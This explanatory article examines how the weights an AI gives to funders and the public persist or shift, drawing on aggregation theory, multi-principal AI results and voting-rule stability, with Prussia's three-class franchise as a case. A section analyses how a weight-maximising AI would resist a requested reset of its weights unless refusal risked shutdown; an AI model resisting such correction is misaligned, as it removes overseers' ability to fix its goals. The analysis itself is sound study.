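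Outside data also reflect some weighting of stakeholders. If the company chooses data that favour it 4 to 1, they will keep the model's weights near that ratio. And once most people have used a model for years, developers may struggle to find raters it hasn't influenced. Text from before its release avoids this problem but doesn't include what people have come to want since.

Competition can weaken the feedback loops in which users leave a model or adopt its views. People who leave one chatbot can join another, whose developers then learn from them, and the first company has a commercial reason to win them back. Competition does less to counter inherited preferences if rival developers train on each other's outputs or use the same model as a judge. It also does little for people affected by an AI that decides where to build factories, since they can't switch to another. But people who can't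 leave stay in the data as long as the developers still ask for their views.

Users who resist influence also help prevent lock-in. In Qiu and colleagues' model, enough distrust keeps the system below the lock-in threshold, and the researchers also mention fact-checking as a force against lock-in. But people who distrust an AI may stop using it, and their views then count for less in its next round of training. Their resistance can correct the stakeholder weights only if they keep giving feedback or developers seek them out.

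## What happens to the weights inside an AI that serves several parties

In a trained chatbot, the funder's excess weight is a tendency that nobody wrote down. Developers could instead give an AI explicit weights, like the 4 and the 1 in the original example, and build it to maximize the weighted total. If the parties have the same beliefs and are equally patient, such an AI keeps its first weights as long as it runs. If their beliefs or patience differ, the weights shift toward the party that forecasts better or is more willing to wait, so a 4 to 1 excess can shrink or grow without anyone deciding to change it.

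### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the standard argument for adding up preferences with fixed weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for AI agents. It assumes that:

- Each party judges risky options by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
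- The AI judges options in the same way, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- If every party is indifferent between two options, the AI is indifferent too.

It follows that

AI's utility = constant + w₁ × company's utility + w₂ × public's utility

and that the same weights apply in every situation.

Suppose one site for a factory is worth 10 to the company and 0 to the public, a second is worth 0 to the company and 10 to the public, and a third is worth 5 to each. Both parties are indifferent between the third site and a coin toss between the first two. The AI must be indifferent too, so its score for the third site must be halfway between its scores for the others. The same reasoning about other mixtures rules out every formula except a weighted sum. Some people would object that the third site guarantees something to each party, while the coin toss leaves one of them with nothing,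 but an AI that meets the assumptions can't prefer the third site for that reason.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers proved the result in several other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also shows that an AI's utility is still close to a weighted sum if the AI only slightly violates the condition linking its preferences to those of the parties.

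The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and the weights can't be interpreted until each party's utilities have a fixed scale. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains, multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Developers could multiply the company's utilities by ten and cut its weight from 4 to 0.4, and the AI would appear to favour the public while making the same choices.

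Developers can put the parties' utilities on a common scale by giving each party's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Weights of 4 to 1 then mean that taking the company from its worst outcome to its best counts four times as much as doing the same for the public. But if the public could lose lives and the company could lose a year's profit, even equal weights strongly favour the company, because they count its lost profit as much as the public's lost lives. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes comparisons between people as "entering through the weights", so anyone who sets the weights is making such comparisons, knowingly or not. Changes in the weights are easier to interpret, because if the ratio between them doubles while the scales stay fixed, it would also have doubled on any other fixed scales. The ratio at which the parties count equally still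 depends on which scales the developers chose.

### How forecasts shift the weights

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop the assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities. Two or more principals, the parties on whose behalf an AI acts, choose its policy before it starts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by its own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that, at every step, a Pareto-optimal AI for principals A and B must choose the action with the highest value of

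(A's first weight × probability A gave to the observations so far × A's expected utility) + (the same product for B)

If the two principals share the same beliefs, they assign equal probabilities to what the AI observes, and the ratio of their weights never changes. Harsanyi's weighted sum is this special case. If their beliefs differ, the AI in effect multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI has observed.

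The shift results from a trade that both sides want. When the principals choose the policy, each cares most about the futures it thinks likely. Principal A loses little by giving up influence in a future it considers improbable, and principal B gains a lot if B expects that future.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

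If the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27, because colour has no effect on how such a robot scores the options. Unless options tie, it either splits the cake or gives it all to the same person, whatever the colour, and even ties don't let it reach 27 for both.

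In the 4 to 1 case, suppose the funder's forecasts give each observation 1.1 times the probability that the public's do. After 20 observations the ratio is

4 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 27

to 1. If the public forecasts better by the same factor, the ratio falls to 4 / 1.1¹⁵ ≈ 0.96 after 15 observations, which is just below even.

A 10% gain on every observation is a large advantage, since even a good forecaster is often unlucky. Suppose the AI watches a series of events that each have a 55% chance of happening, and the funder puts the chance at 55% while the public puts it at 50%. The ratio of the funder's weight to the public's then rises by 10% whenever an event happens and falls by 10% whenever it doesn't. The ratio would typically take about 380 observations to reach 27 to 1, and an AI that monitors markets or factories might make that many in a day.

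The weights change by the same algebra used to update beliefs on evidence, so the AI behaves as if it were gradually learning whose values are correct. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this reading a bit unnatural, because it treats success in predicting facts as evidence about what ought to happen. The shift is justified because both parties wanted the bet, not because being right about the colour of a cake makes someone more deserving of it.

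The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the company forecasts better because it has private sales data, the public would probably want to adopt the company's forecasts once it found out, and the ratio would stay at 4. Critch suggests that parties might trade information for weight, in which case the company could gain by selling what it knows as well as by betting on it. Critch also warns that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a later paper on the same theorem, doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. The reviewer also thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side.

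Pitis raises a different objection, that the bets leave people worse off when the AI knows more than they do. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can calculate that the bet will give Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, while an even split would give them 20 each. Pitis therefore recommends trying to bring the parties' probabilities together. An AI could do this by applying its own forecasts to everyone's utilities, and its initial weights would then stay the same. Developers whose AI forecasts better than its owners have a good reason to choose this design, so weights of 4 to 1 may be more likely to last than Critch and Russell's theorem suggests.

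### How patience shifts the weights

A party's discount factor is the value it places on a benefit next year as a fraction of the same benefit now. Suppose the funder's factor is 0.97 and the public's is 0.99. When the AI launches, a unit of benefit to the funder in year 68 counts for 4 × 0.97⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50, and a unit of benefit to the public in that year counts for 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50. The best plan at launch therefore treats the two equally in year 68. If the AI keeps to the plan, the ratio after t years is

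4 × (0.97 / 0.99)ᵗ

which reaches even after about 68 years. With the factors the other way round, it would reach 16 to 1 in the same time. These changes are slow compared with the effect of forecasts. A single observation that one party predicts 1.1 times as well moves the ratio as far as nearly five years of this difference in patience.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, prove that a planner who adds up weighted utilities and never reverses a plan must shift the weights in this way. This is consistent with Critch and Russell, whose weights never change when beliefs are shared. Critch and Russell measure each party's utility over the AI's whole history as seen from the start, and the weights on those totals stay at 4 to 1. The weights shift when we measure only the benefits still to come. Millner and Heal show that the two descriptions lead to the same choices.

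Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work out what this means for a group that shares an income. Impatient members get larger shares early on and patient members get larger shares later. In one example, an impatient member who discounts the future at 20% a year starts with four times the weight of a patient member who discounts at 5%. Because neither much minds ups and downs in income, the efficient plan gives nearly everything to the impatient member at first and to the patient member later, switching after about nine years. Excess weight can therefore disappear quite quickly if the difference in patience is large.

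If the weights don't shift, a group whose members discount the future differently can break its own plans. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine Constantine, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with a factor of 0.8, who decide jointly by adding their utilities with equal weight. Today they compare 10 units tomorrow with 15 units the day after. The 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. When tomorrow comes, the immediate 10 units are worth 20 in total and the later 15 are worth 19.5, so they take the 10. Changing the weights overnight from 1:1 to 8:5 in favour of Patience would keep them to the plan.

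Jackson and Yariv conclude that when people differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences must be inconsistent over time unless it follows just one person. Millner and Heal reply that this holds only if the group has to judge the future the same way at every date. If the weights can depend on the date, the group can be consistent.

The evidence on what real groups do is mixed. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for others who had different discount factors. About three quarters showed a bias toward the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. However, Millner and Heal point out that nobody in the experiment had to revisit an earlier plan, so it couldn't show whether people would have kept to one. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), in which the data often fit a consistent plan with shifting weights.

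### Why an efficient AI would resist a correction

Suppose that the parties don't differ in beliefs or patience, so the AI still has its original weights after ten years, and the public asks the developers to reset them to 1 to 1. Judged by the AI's current weights, the reset would make every choice it changes worse. An AI built only to maximise its weighted total therefore has no reason to accept the reset, unless refusing would lower that total more, for example because the public would shut the system down.

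The parties may also have reason to rule out changes in advance, because changing the weights can leave both of them worse off. Suppose everyone knows from the start that the AI will weight the company over the public 4 to 1 for ten years and equally after that. In the first decade, it can take an action that gains the company 1 point and loses the public 3. In the second, it can take one that gains the company 2 points and loses the public 2.5. It takes the first action (4 − 3 = 1) and refuses the second (2 − 2.5 = −0.5), so the company ends up 1 point ahead and the public 3 points behind. If it had refused the first and taken the second, the company would be 2 points ahead and the public only 2.5 behind. A fixed ratio of 2 to 1 would have produced this result, which is better for both.

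This is a drawback of a correction that everyone expects, but it's a weak argument against one that comes as a surprise. By year ten, nobody can trade outcomes in the first decade for outcomes later. For the decisions that remain, an AI with weights of 1 to 1 is just as Pareto-optimal as one with weights of 4 to 1. Critch notes that an AI that serves one player and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal. Efficiency is a reason to keep the weights steady once they are right, but it can't establish which weights are right.

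In the original example, a reset would also carry out the parties' agreement to count equally. The AI would still resist it, because its goals contain the weights the developers gave it, not the ones the parties chose.

Pitis calls the underlying problem a "first period dictatorship". If an AI never reverses its plans, the preferences it starts with determine everything that follows, and Pitis argues that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. One remedy Pitis proposes is to reset the weights at regular intervals. Another, called historical discounting, mixes the old weights with newly chosen ones at every step. Suppose the company has 80% of the weight, and each year the AI keeps 90% of its old weights and takes the other 10% from a new, equal weighting. After ten years the company has about 60% of the weight, so its weight has fallen from 4 times the other party's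 to about 1.5 times.

The first decision-maker can lose little. Pitis simulates someone who balances work against play and whose tastes change over ten steps. When the agent keeps 90% of its old weights at each step, the person's first self gets 97% of the value of its ideal plan, and the agent still ends up following the new tastes. Someone who discounts the future cares little about far-off events, and so loses little by giving up control over them. A very patient funder would lose more. The method also depends on who chooses the new weights, since a company that set them at 4 to 1 in its own favor every year would keep its excess weight.

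### Whether the parties would keep to the deal

Once the robot has seen that the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and has a strong reason to reopen the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, simulates an AI that moves across a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believes that every move goes as intended, and the second believes that a fifth of them slip. On a grid without slips, the AI initially headed for the second principal's goal. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After eight in a row, that weight had risen about sixfold and the AI turned toward the first principal's goal. The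 second principal's expected reward then dropped sharply. On a slippery grid, the first move slipped, and the first principal's weight fell to zero because that principal had thought slips impossible. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal who loses out in this way may be tempted to end the cooperation.

Whether a losing party can act on that temptation depends on its power. Critch and Russell leave principals who keep some control over the AI to future work, but a funder that owns the computers and can retrain the system is such a principal. Suppose the public forecasts better by a factor of 1.1 for 15 observations, and then the company does so for 15. If both keep to the deal, the ratio of the company's weight to the public's falls from 4 to just below 1, then returns to 4. If the company restores the ratio to 4 whenever it drops below that, the ratio stays at 4 for the first 15 observations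 and then climbs to about 17. The company would keep its gains but reverse any loss that took the ratio below 4, so its advantage over what the deal would have given it could never shrink.

Outside options also matter before the deal. Critch points out that the theorem does not account for what each party could get without an agreement, and that parties may exaggerate those alternatives to obtain a higher initial weight. A company that could build the AI alone can credibly threaten to leave, while the public usually has to rely on the law.

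Fairness is one reason to hold a funder to a deal that has turned against it. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who looked only at the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that their shares were equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already had the benefit of her share. An impatient funder that enjoyed its extra weight in the early years and then asked for a 4 to 1 weighting again would be in Ada's position.

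The twins were both present when they received their shares, but many of the people a long-lived AI affects will not have been. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a nation that finds an oil field large enough to last for generations. They think each generation would probably decide how much oil to extract according to its own views, not its predecessors' plan. The 68-year calculation raises the same problem, because most of the adults who made up the public at the start will have died by the time the ratio reaches even, and their successors never agreed to wait.

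People left out of the agreement have an even stronger objection. Pareto-optimality protects only the principals, so a policy that two companies agree on could harm everyone else and still be Pareto-optimal. Outsiders start with a weight of zero, and neither accurate forecasts nor patience can raise it, since any multiple of zero is zero. It stays at zero unless someone changes the weights directly.

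## When the weighted parties vote on changing the weights

Changing the weights directly requires a decision, and the parties who make it often vote using those same weights. A funder with too much weight then has too much influence over whether that weight is reduced. Whether the reduction can pass depends mostly on whether the other parties can reach the required total without the funder, and a single vote can decide that.

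### Votes and voting power

Suppose a council sets the goals of an AI. The funder has 3 votes, four other parties have 1 each, and a motion needs 4 of the 7 votes to pass. A party's voting power is how often its choice decides the result. The four small parties can vote yes or no in 16 combinations, and the funder decides the result in all but the two where they vote unanimously. A small party decides only when the rest of the council supplies exactly 3 yes votes. This happens in 2 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, when either the funder is the only one in favour or the other three small parties are in favour and the funder is against. The funder therefore has three times as many votes as each small party but seven times as much voting power.

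The four can still correct the weights. If they all back a motion to give every party one vote, it passes by 4 to 3.

Now give the funder a fourth vote, so that there are 8 votes and a majority is 5. The four others have only 4 votes between them, so nothing can pass without the funder's consent, including a motion to reduce its weight. The funder's power over ordinary business has hardly changed, since it now decides in 15 combinations instead of 14. Someone who watched only ordinary decisions might not notice that the funder had gained a veto over reform. (Such vetoes also mattered in Prussia and at the International Monetary Fund, which both gave votes for money.)

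These counts treat every combination as equally likely, but real parties have allies. If one of the four is a supplier that always votes with the funder, the two have 4 of the 7 votes, and the funder has a veto in practice. If the four always vote together against the funder, its 3 votes never decide anything.

### Self-stable constitutions

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. Everyone in their model has one vote, and a rule is a threshold, the number of yes votes that a change needs. Voters don't know what the future issues will be, but they know how likely they are to favour change, and they prefer the rule that will most often give them the result they want. Voters who favour change more often than others want a lower threshold. A threshold of s votes is self-stable if no other threshold would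 get s votes to replace it.

If every voter has the same probability of favouring change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if that probability is very low, because each voter is still more likely to be in the larger camp than the smaller one, and so wants the larger camp to win.

When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters favour change half the time, a fourth 3/8 of the time and a fifth 3/16 of the time. The first three prefer a threshold of 2 votes, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. If the threshold is 3, the three who want 2 can vote to lower it. Once it is 2, the other two can vote to raise it again. A threshold of 4 falls to 3, and nobody wants 1 or 5, so the threshold keeps changing.

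Using one rule for both ordinary business and amendments causes the trouble, because lowering the threshold for ordinary business also makes it easier to change the threshold. Barbera and Jackson therefore define a constitution as a pair of thresholds, s for ordinary business and S for changing s. A constitution is self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of at least S voters. Every society has at least one self-stable constitution, since simple majority for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments is always self-stable. At least one voter will object to raising the threshold, and at least one will object to lowering it.

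The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments is less reliable. Suppose 11 of 16 voters favour change 99% of the time and the other 5 favour it 1% of the time. The 11 would like to lower the ordinary threshold below a majority, and they can do so because they make up just over two-thirds of the voters.

Until 2000, school bonds and taxes in California needed two-thirds of the votes cast, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a bare majority. That year, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond under either threshold. An AI project would make the same mistake if it required a two-thirds vote to cut the public's weight but let a bare majority repeal that requirement. A bare majority could then cut the public's weight by repealing the requirement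 first.

### When the votes are unequal

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) extends the question to voters with different weights. It studies decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchain software and usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. In its model, the voters share a belief about how future votes will divide, and each prefers the rule that would more often produce the decision they want. A rule is self-maintaining if no other rule can defeat it in a vote held under the existing rule.

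Suppose each of the five parties on the council is equally likely to be for or against any future motion, independently of the others. A party then gets its way whenever it decides the result and half the time when it doesn't:

| Votes of funder and each other party | Votes needed | Funder gets its way | Each other party gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 of 5 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 and 1 | 4 of 6 | 81% | 63% |
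| 3 and 1 | 4 of 7 | 94% | 56% |
| 4 and 1 | 5 of 8 | 97% | 53% |
| Funder decides alone | – | 100% | 50% |

Under the 3-vote rule, the four small parties would gain from equal votes and can adopt them. Under the 4-vote rule, the only weighted rule the funder would prefer is one that lets it decide alone. That change would lower each of the other parties from 53% to 50%, so none of them would supply the fifth vote. The weights therefore can't move in either direction, and the excess lasts.

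Equal votes are not safe either, because any three of the five parties could vote to take away the other two's votes. That would give each of the three a 75% chance of getting its way, up from 69%. If the funder is one of the three, two of the parties that voted for a successful correction could then lose their votes.

One of Gafni's theorems shows that only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. The theorem assumes that each voter is equally likely to be for or against any motion, independently of the other voters, and that a voter who is indifferent between two rules may vote either way. It also assumes that the possible replacements include every rule under which adding supporters never defeats a motion and a unanimous vote always wins.

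The theorem depends heavily on the ties. In the 4-vote council, the parties could switch to a rule under which either the funder alone or the four others together can pass a motion. Everyone would get their way as often as before, so the switch could go through if indifferent parties may vote for a change. The new rule would be strange, because the funder could pass a motion and the others could then pass its opposite. No weighted majority rule allows this, and Gafni shows that the 4-vote rule survives if every replacement has to be a weighted majority rule.

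Other assumptions give different survivors. If indifferent voters back the existing rule, three kinds of weighted rule are self-maintaining whatever belief the voters share:

- one voter decides alone;
- three voters decide by majority and the rest have no influence;
- one voter has a veto but needs the support of one other voter from a given list.

The 4-vote rule belongs to the last kind. All but the dictatorship are protected because a change needs the support of two voters who already get their way whenever they agree. A new rule can help one of them only by hurting the other, so they never both want it. The 3-vote rule lacks this protection because the four small parties can act together.

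At the other extreme, any weighted rule can survive if the parties share certain expectations about future decisions. If everyone expects the next decisions to set the funder and one small party against the other three, that small party will want to keep the 3-vote rule. A proposal to correct the weights then gets only 3 of the 4 votes it needs.

Gafni's results therefore suggest that a funder with a veto can expect to keep it under a wide range of beliefs, while a funder one vote short of a veto depends on the others failing to unite. They don't show that power always ends up with one voter.

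A separate amendment rule protects more arrangements. Gafni proves that if changing the voting rule takes unanimity and indifferent voters back the existing rule, every weighted rule that can't end in a tie will survive under any shared belief. Requiring unanimity makes sense only once the weights are right, because it would secure the 3-vote rule as well as equal votes among five parties, and the four others could no longer correct the 3-vote rule.

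The amendment rule may also be weaker than it looks. Gafni argues that whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency measures under the ordinary rule can often leave the amendment rule with no practical effect. People can also bypass it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required all 13 states to agree to any amendment, but the Constitution that replaced them took effect once nine had ratified it.

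Parties sometimes give up a veto voluntarily. Gafni quotes Craig and de Búrca's textbook on European Union law, according to which Britain's Conservative Party was willing to sacrifice the national veto because unanimity was blocking the market liberalisation it wanted. Britain was giving up its own veto to be free of other countries' vetoes, but a funder with the council's only veto would get nothing comparable in return.

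### What voters do when they look ahead

The voters discussed so far consider only the next rule, not what might later replace it. Gafni also used a computer to check every weighted majority rule for up to five farsighted voters. If each party is equally likely to be for or against any motion, 80 of the 1,683 rules for five voters are self-maintaining when voters are short-sighted, and farsighted voters would keep another 86.

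One of the additional surviving rules is equivalent to giving the funder 2 votes and the others 1 each, with 4 of 6 needed. Short-sighted parties would go on to equal votes, which would raise the four small parties from 63% to 69%. But under equal votes, three parties could soon exclude the other two, leaving at least one of the four at 50%. A party that fears being left out would therefore refuse equal votes. Starting from the 3-vote rule, the four could agree to cut the funder to 2 votes and stop there, so the funder's advantage over each of them would shrink from 3-to-1 to 2-to-1 and then persist.

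Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, prove a more general result about patient, farsighted people. In their model, each arrangement determines both what everyone receives and which groups can change it. An arrangement is stable if no group with the power to change it prefers another stable arrangement. An arrangement can therefore last even when a powerful group would prefer a different one, as long as every arrangement the group prefers would soon give way to one it likes less.

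One example is a club that always consists of the most senior people. Everyone wants to belong, members prefer a smaller club, and a majority of members can change its size. A club of three shrinks to two, because the two senior members outvote the third. A club of four is stable. Cutting it to three would take three votes, and the third member would oppose this, knowing that a club of three would shrink to two. Only two members would support cutting it directly to two. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Starting with eight members instead of seven therefore doubles the club's final size from four to eight.

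In Gafni's model of how many people a ruling group will admit, the group's final size also depends on its starting size. Members benefit both from dividing what the group already owns, which favours a small group, and from making correct decisions, which favours a large one because a majority of many independent judges is more often right. When division accounts for 60% of the benefits and each member judges correctly 60% of the time, a single ruler, a small oligarchy and a committee of 217 are all stable. Groups that start large enough settle at 217, while smaller ones can shrink to a small oligarchy. When division accounts for 90% of the benefits, no large committee is stable. Gafni concludes that an organisation may need to spread power very widely at the start to stay inclusive. Gafni also suggests that if AI makes each person a better judge, the stable group may be much smaller, because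 there is less to gain from consulting many people.

Looking ahead can also block a reform that would benefit everyone. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, where the middle class would be more secure and invest more. But the middle class would then have the power to bring in democracy, which the elite likes least, so a patient elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

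A funder with a veto could face the same choice. Suppose it gets 5 points a year from the present arrangement, would get 6 if a public assembly had a limited say (because more people would trust the AI), and would get 2 if the assembly took full control. Suppose also that, once it had a limited say, the assembly could take full control after one year and would want to. The funder then has to choose between 5 points every year and 6 points once followed by 2 every year after that. It would accept the reform only if it valued each year's benefits at less than a quarter of the previous year's. The deadlock arises because the assembly can't make a binding promise to stop at a limited say, though both sides would gain if it could.

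### Boards, shareholders and assemblies

A company's board resembles Barbera and Jackson's society in that each director normally has one vote. But stakeholders' weights depend mainly on who appoints the directors, and the board often can't change that. Voters in the models also vote independently, which directors appointed by the same body are unlikely to do. A board could therefore have a stable voting rule while the funder's weight changed a great deal, or the reverse.

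Gafni's weighted voters are closer to shareholders, who often have a separate amendment rule as well. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes "failsafe" provisions, in the charter the company had before its public offering, that let stockholders with enough votes change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust's own weight grew without repeated votes. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its special shares entitled it to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Parties who lose by an automatic increase like this have no later vote in which to refuse it, as with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date.

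Unlike the votes in these models, shares can be bought. If votes could be bought too, a funder with 3 votes on the council could buy a fourth from another party and gain its veto without any amendment. Payments could also make an excess grow. Under the 4-vote rule, no small party has a reason to let the funder decide alone, but each would lose only about 3 percentage points if the funder did, and the funder needs to compensate just one of them. Gafni leaves trading out of the model but cites research suggesting that it matters in DAOs. In four large DAOs, the top three or four token holders could together decide almost every vote. Another study found that the balance of voting power had shifted shortly before more than 14% of motions.

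Shareholders may also want things other than winning votes. Before its public offering, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the class of shares that gives its co-founders control of general votes, according to The Information. Shareholders who cared only about how often they got their way would have refused, but others might accept less influence because they trust the founders' judgment or expect the company to be worth more under them. Public shareholders who regret that choice can't reverse it in an ordinary vote while the founders remain united.

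Members of a public assembly have equal votes, but those chosen by lot for a short term have little personal stake in how much voting power they will have later. They may judge a rule by whether it is fair to everyone, and so support corrections that self-interested voters would block. Their short terms could also make the assembly less predictable, and a funder that can't foresee what future members will want may be reluctant to give them any power. An assembly that only advises the company has no vote on the weights. If the company can overrule or dissolve the assembly, a fair and stable voting rule inside it doesn't protect the public's weight in the AI.

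## Two systems that gave votes for money, Prussia and the International Monetary Fund

From 1849 to 1918, Prussia gave more voting weight to men who paid more tax. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has given larger contributors more votes since it was designed at a conference in 1944. Prussia's landowners lost some of their extra weight to industrialists, but ordinary voters gained nothing, and it took a revolution to end the system. The United States' share of IMF contributions has fallen by nearly half, but the country can still veto major changes.

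### How Prussia turned taxes into votes

Men aged 24 or over could vote for the lower house of Prussia's parliament if they had paid tax in the previous year. Officials ranked the voters in each place by how much direct tax they paid. Starting at the top, they put voters in the first class until that class accounted for a third of the total tax, then filled the second class until the two together accounted for two-thirds. Everyone else was in the third class. Each class chose the same number of delegates, and the delegates elected the members of parliament.

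Becker and Hornung, in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise*, give the figures for one ward in the county of Belgard in 1861, where voters paid 1,501 thalers (the Prussian currency) in all:

| Class | Voters | Taxes paid | Share of delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 364 and 237 thalers | One third |
| Second | 2 | 213 and 189 thalers | One third |
| Third | 160 | 102 thalers from one voter, 396 from the other 159 | One third |

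Four men out of 164 chose two-thirds of the delegates. Each of the four had 80 times the weight of any third-class voter, even the one who paid 102 thalers, more than half as much as the poorer of the two men in the second class. Across Prussia, a first-class vote carried on average about 17.5 times the weight of a third-class vote, and the first class contained fewer than 5% of voters.

The weight of a man's vote also depended on how much tax his neighbours paid. The payment needed to enter the first class averaged 56 thalers, but it was 7 in one place and 12,496 in another. Voting was public, so landlords and employers could see how their tenants and workers voted.

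### How the weight moved from landowners to industrialists

Prussia adopted this rule when it had little large-scale industry. Large landowners paid enough tax to fill the upper classes in many places, despite various exemptions. Factory owners then grew rich and paid a rising share of the taxes.

Suppose that the four top taxpayers in Belgard are all landowners, and that an industrialist moves in and pays 1,300 thalers in tax. The total rises to 2,801 thalers, and the industrialist pays more than a third of it, so he has the first class to himself. The two richest landowners drop to the second class, and the other two join the third, which now has 162 voters. Although the rule hasn't changed, the landowners' combined share of the votes falls from two-thirds to about one-third. The gap between the top and the bottom widens, because the industrialist has 162 times the weight of a third-class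 voter, and nobody had more than 80 times before.

Becker and Hornung describe the same process on a larger scale. In industrial regions, the new rich pushed part of the old elite out of the upper classes, and votes became more unequal. In farming regions, where landowners' incomes changed less, the distribution of votes also changed less. The landowners' early excess weight therefore shrank in places with new industry, while the weight of the richest taxpayers, whoever they were, grew.

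### How members of parliament used their votes

Historians have generally thought that the three-class system protected conservatism and served the landed nobility. To test this view, Becker and Hornung collected all 329 votes between 1867 and 1903 in which the lower house recorded how each member voted. They used a statistical method that places members close together if they tend to vote the same way, so they didn't have to decide in advance which side of each vote was liberal. Two dimensions, liberal to conservative and secular to religious, were enough to classify 96% of the individual votes correctly.

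Members from constituencies with more unequal votes were more liberal, contrary to the usual view. Moving from a constituency with fairly equal votes by Prussian standards (the 10th percentile) to a very unequal one (the 90th) shifted a member's position by about 20% toward the liberal maximum. Unequal landownership had the opposite effect, as the usual view would predict. The link between unequal votes and liberal voting was stronger where large firms were common. Unequal votes had no clear effect on the religious dimension, where rich and poor were not on opposite sides.

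Becker and Hornung also examined five important votes. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in vote inequality would have raised a member's chance of taking the liberal side by up to 20%, enough to reverse the result in two of the five. Liberals in this period wanted low taxes, free markets and better transport. In 1899, for instance, conservatives voted down a canal that would have let cheap American grain compete with their own.

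The result held after the researchers allowed for industrial employment, urbanisation, religion and literacy, which might otherwise have explained why industrial areas were more liberal. It also held when they used only differences in the size of the first class, which depended largely on how much the richest local taxpayer happened to pay. This is good evidence that extra votes served whoever had the money at the time, rather than the group that had it when the system began.

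It is much weaker evidence that the system made Prussia more liberal. All the constituencies used the three-class rule, so comparing them can't show what parliament would have done with equal votes. Men elected the German Reichstag with equal votes, and the Social Democrats, the main workers' party, had seats there from its first year, 1871. They won no seats in Prussia's lower house until 1908. Factory owners and workers shared some interests, such as free schooling, and on those questions the owners' extra votes may have helped both. Those extra votes would not have helped workers who wanted higher taxes on factory owners.

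### Why reform failed and what ended the system

A new law needed the agreement of the King, the appointed upper house and the lower house, whose members owed their seats to the three-class rule, so any one of the three could block equal votes. Becker and Hornung cite Daniel Ziblatt's study of a 1912 vote on abolishing the system. Members from constituencies with very unequal landownership were more likely to defend it, while income inequality made no clear difference. Landowners had lost influence in industrial areas, but they still had enough elsewhere to stop a reform that would have reduced it further.

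The First World War weakened the opposition to reform but did not end it. Wilhelm II, the German emperor and King of Prussia, promised changes in 1917, but the lower house rejected equal votes in May 1918. In November, revolution overthrew the monarchy, and the new government gave men and women equal votes by decree, without going through the old system's procedures. That system had lasted almost 70 years.

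### Quotas, votes and the formula of 1944

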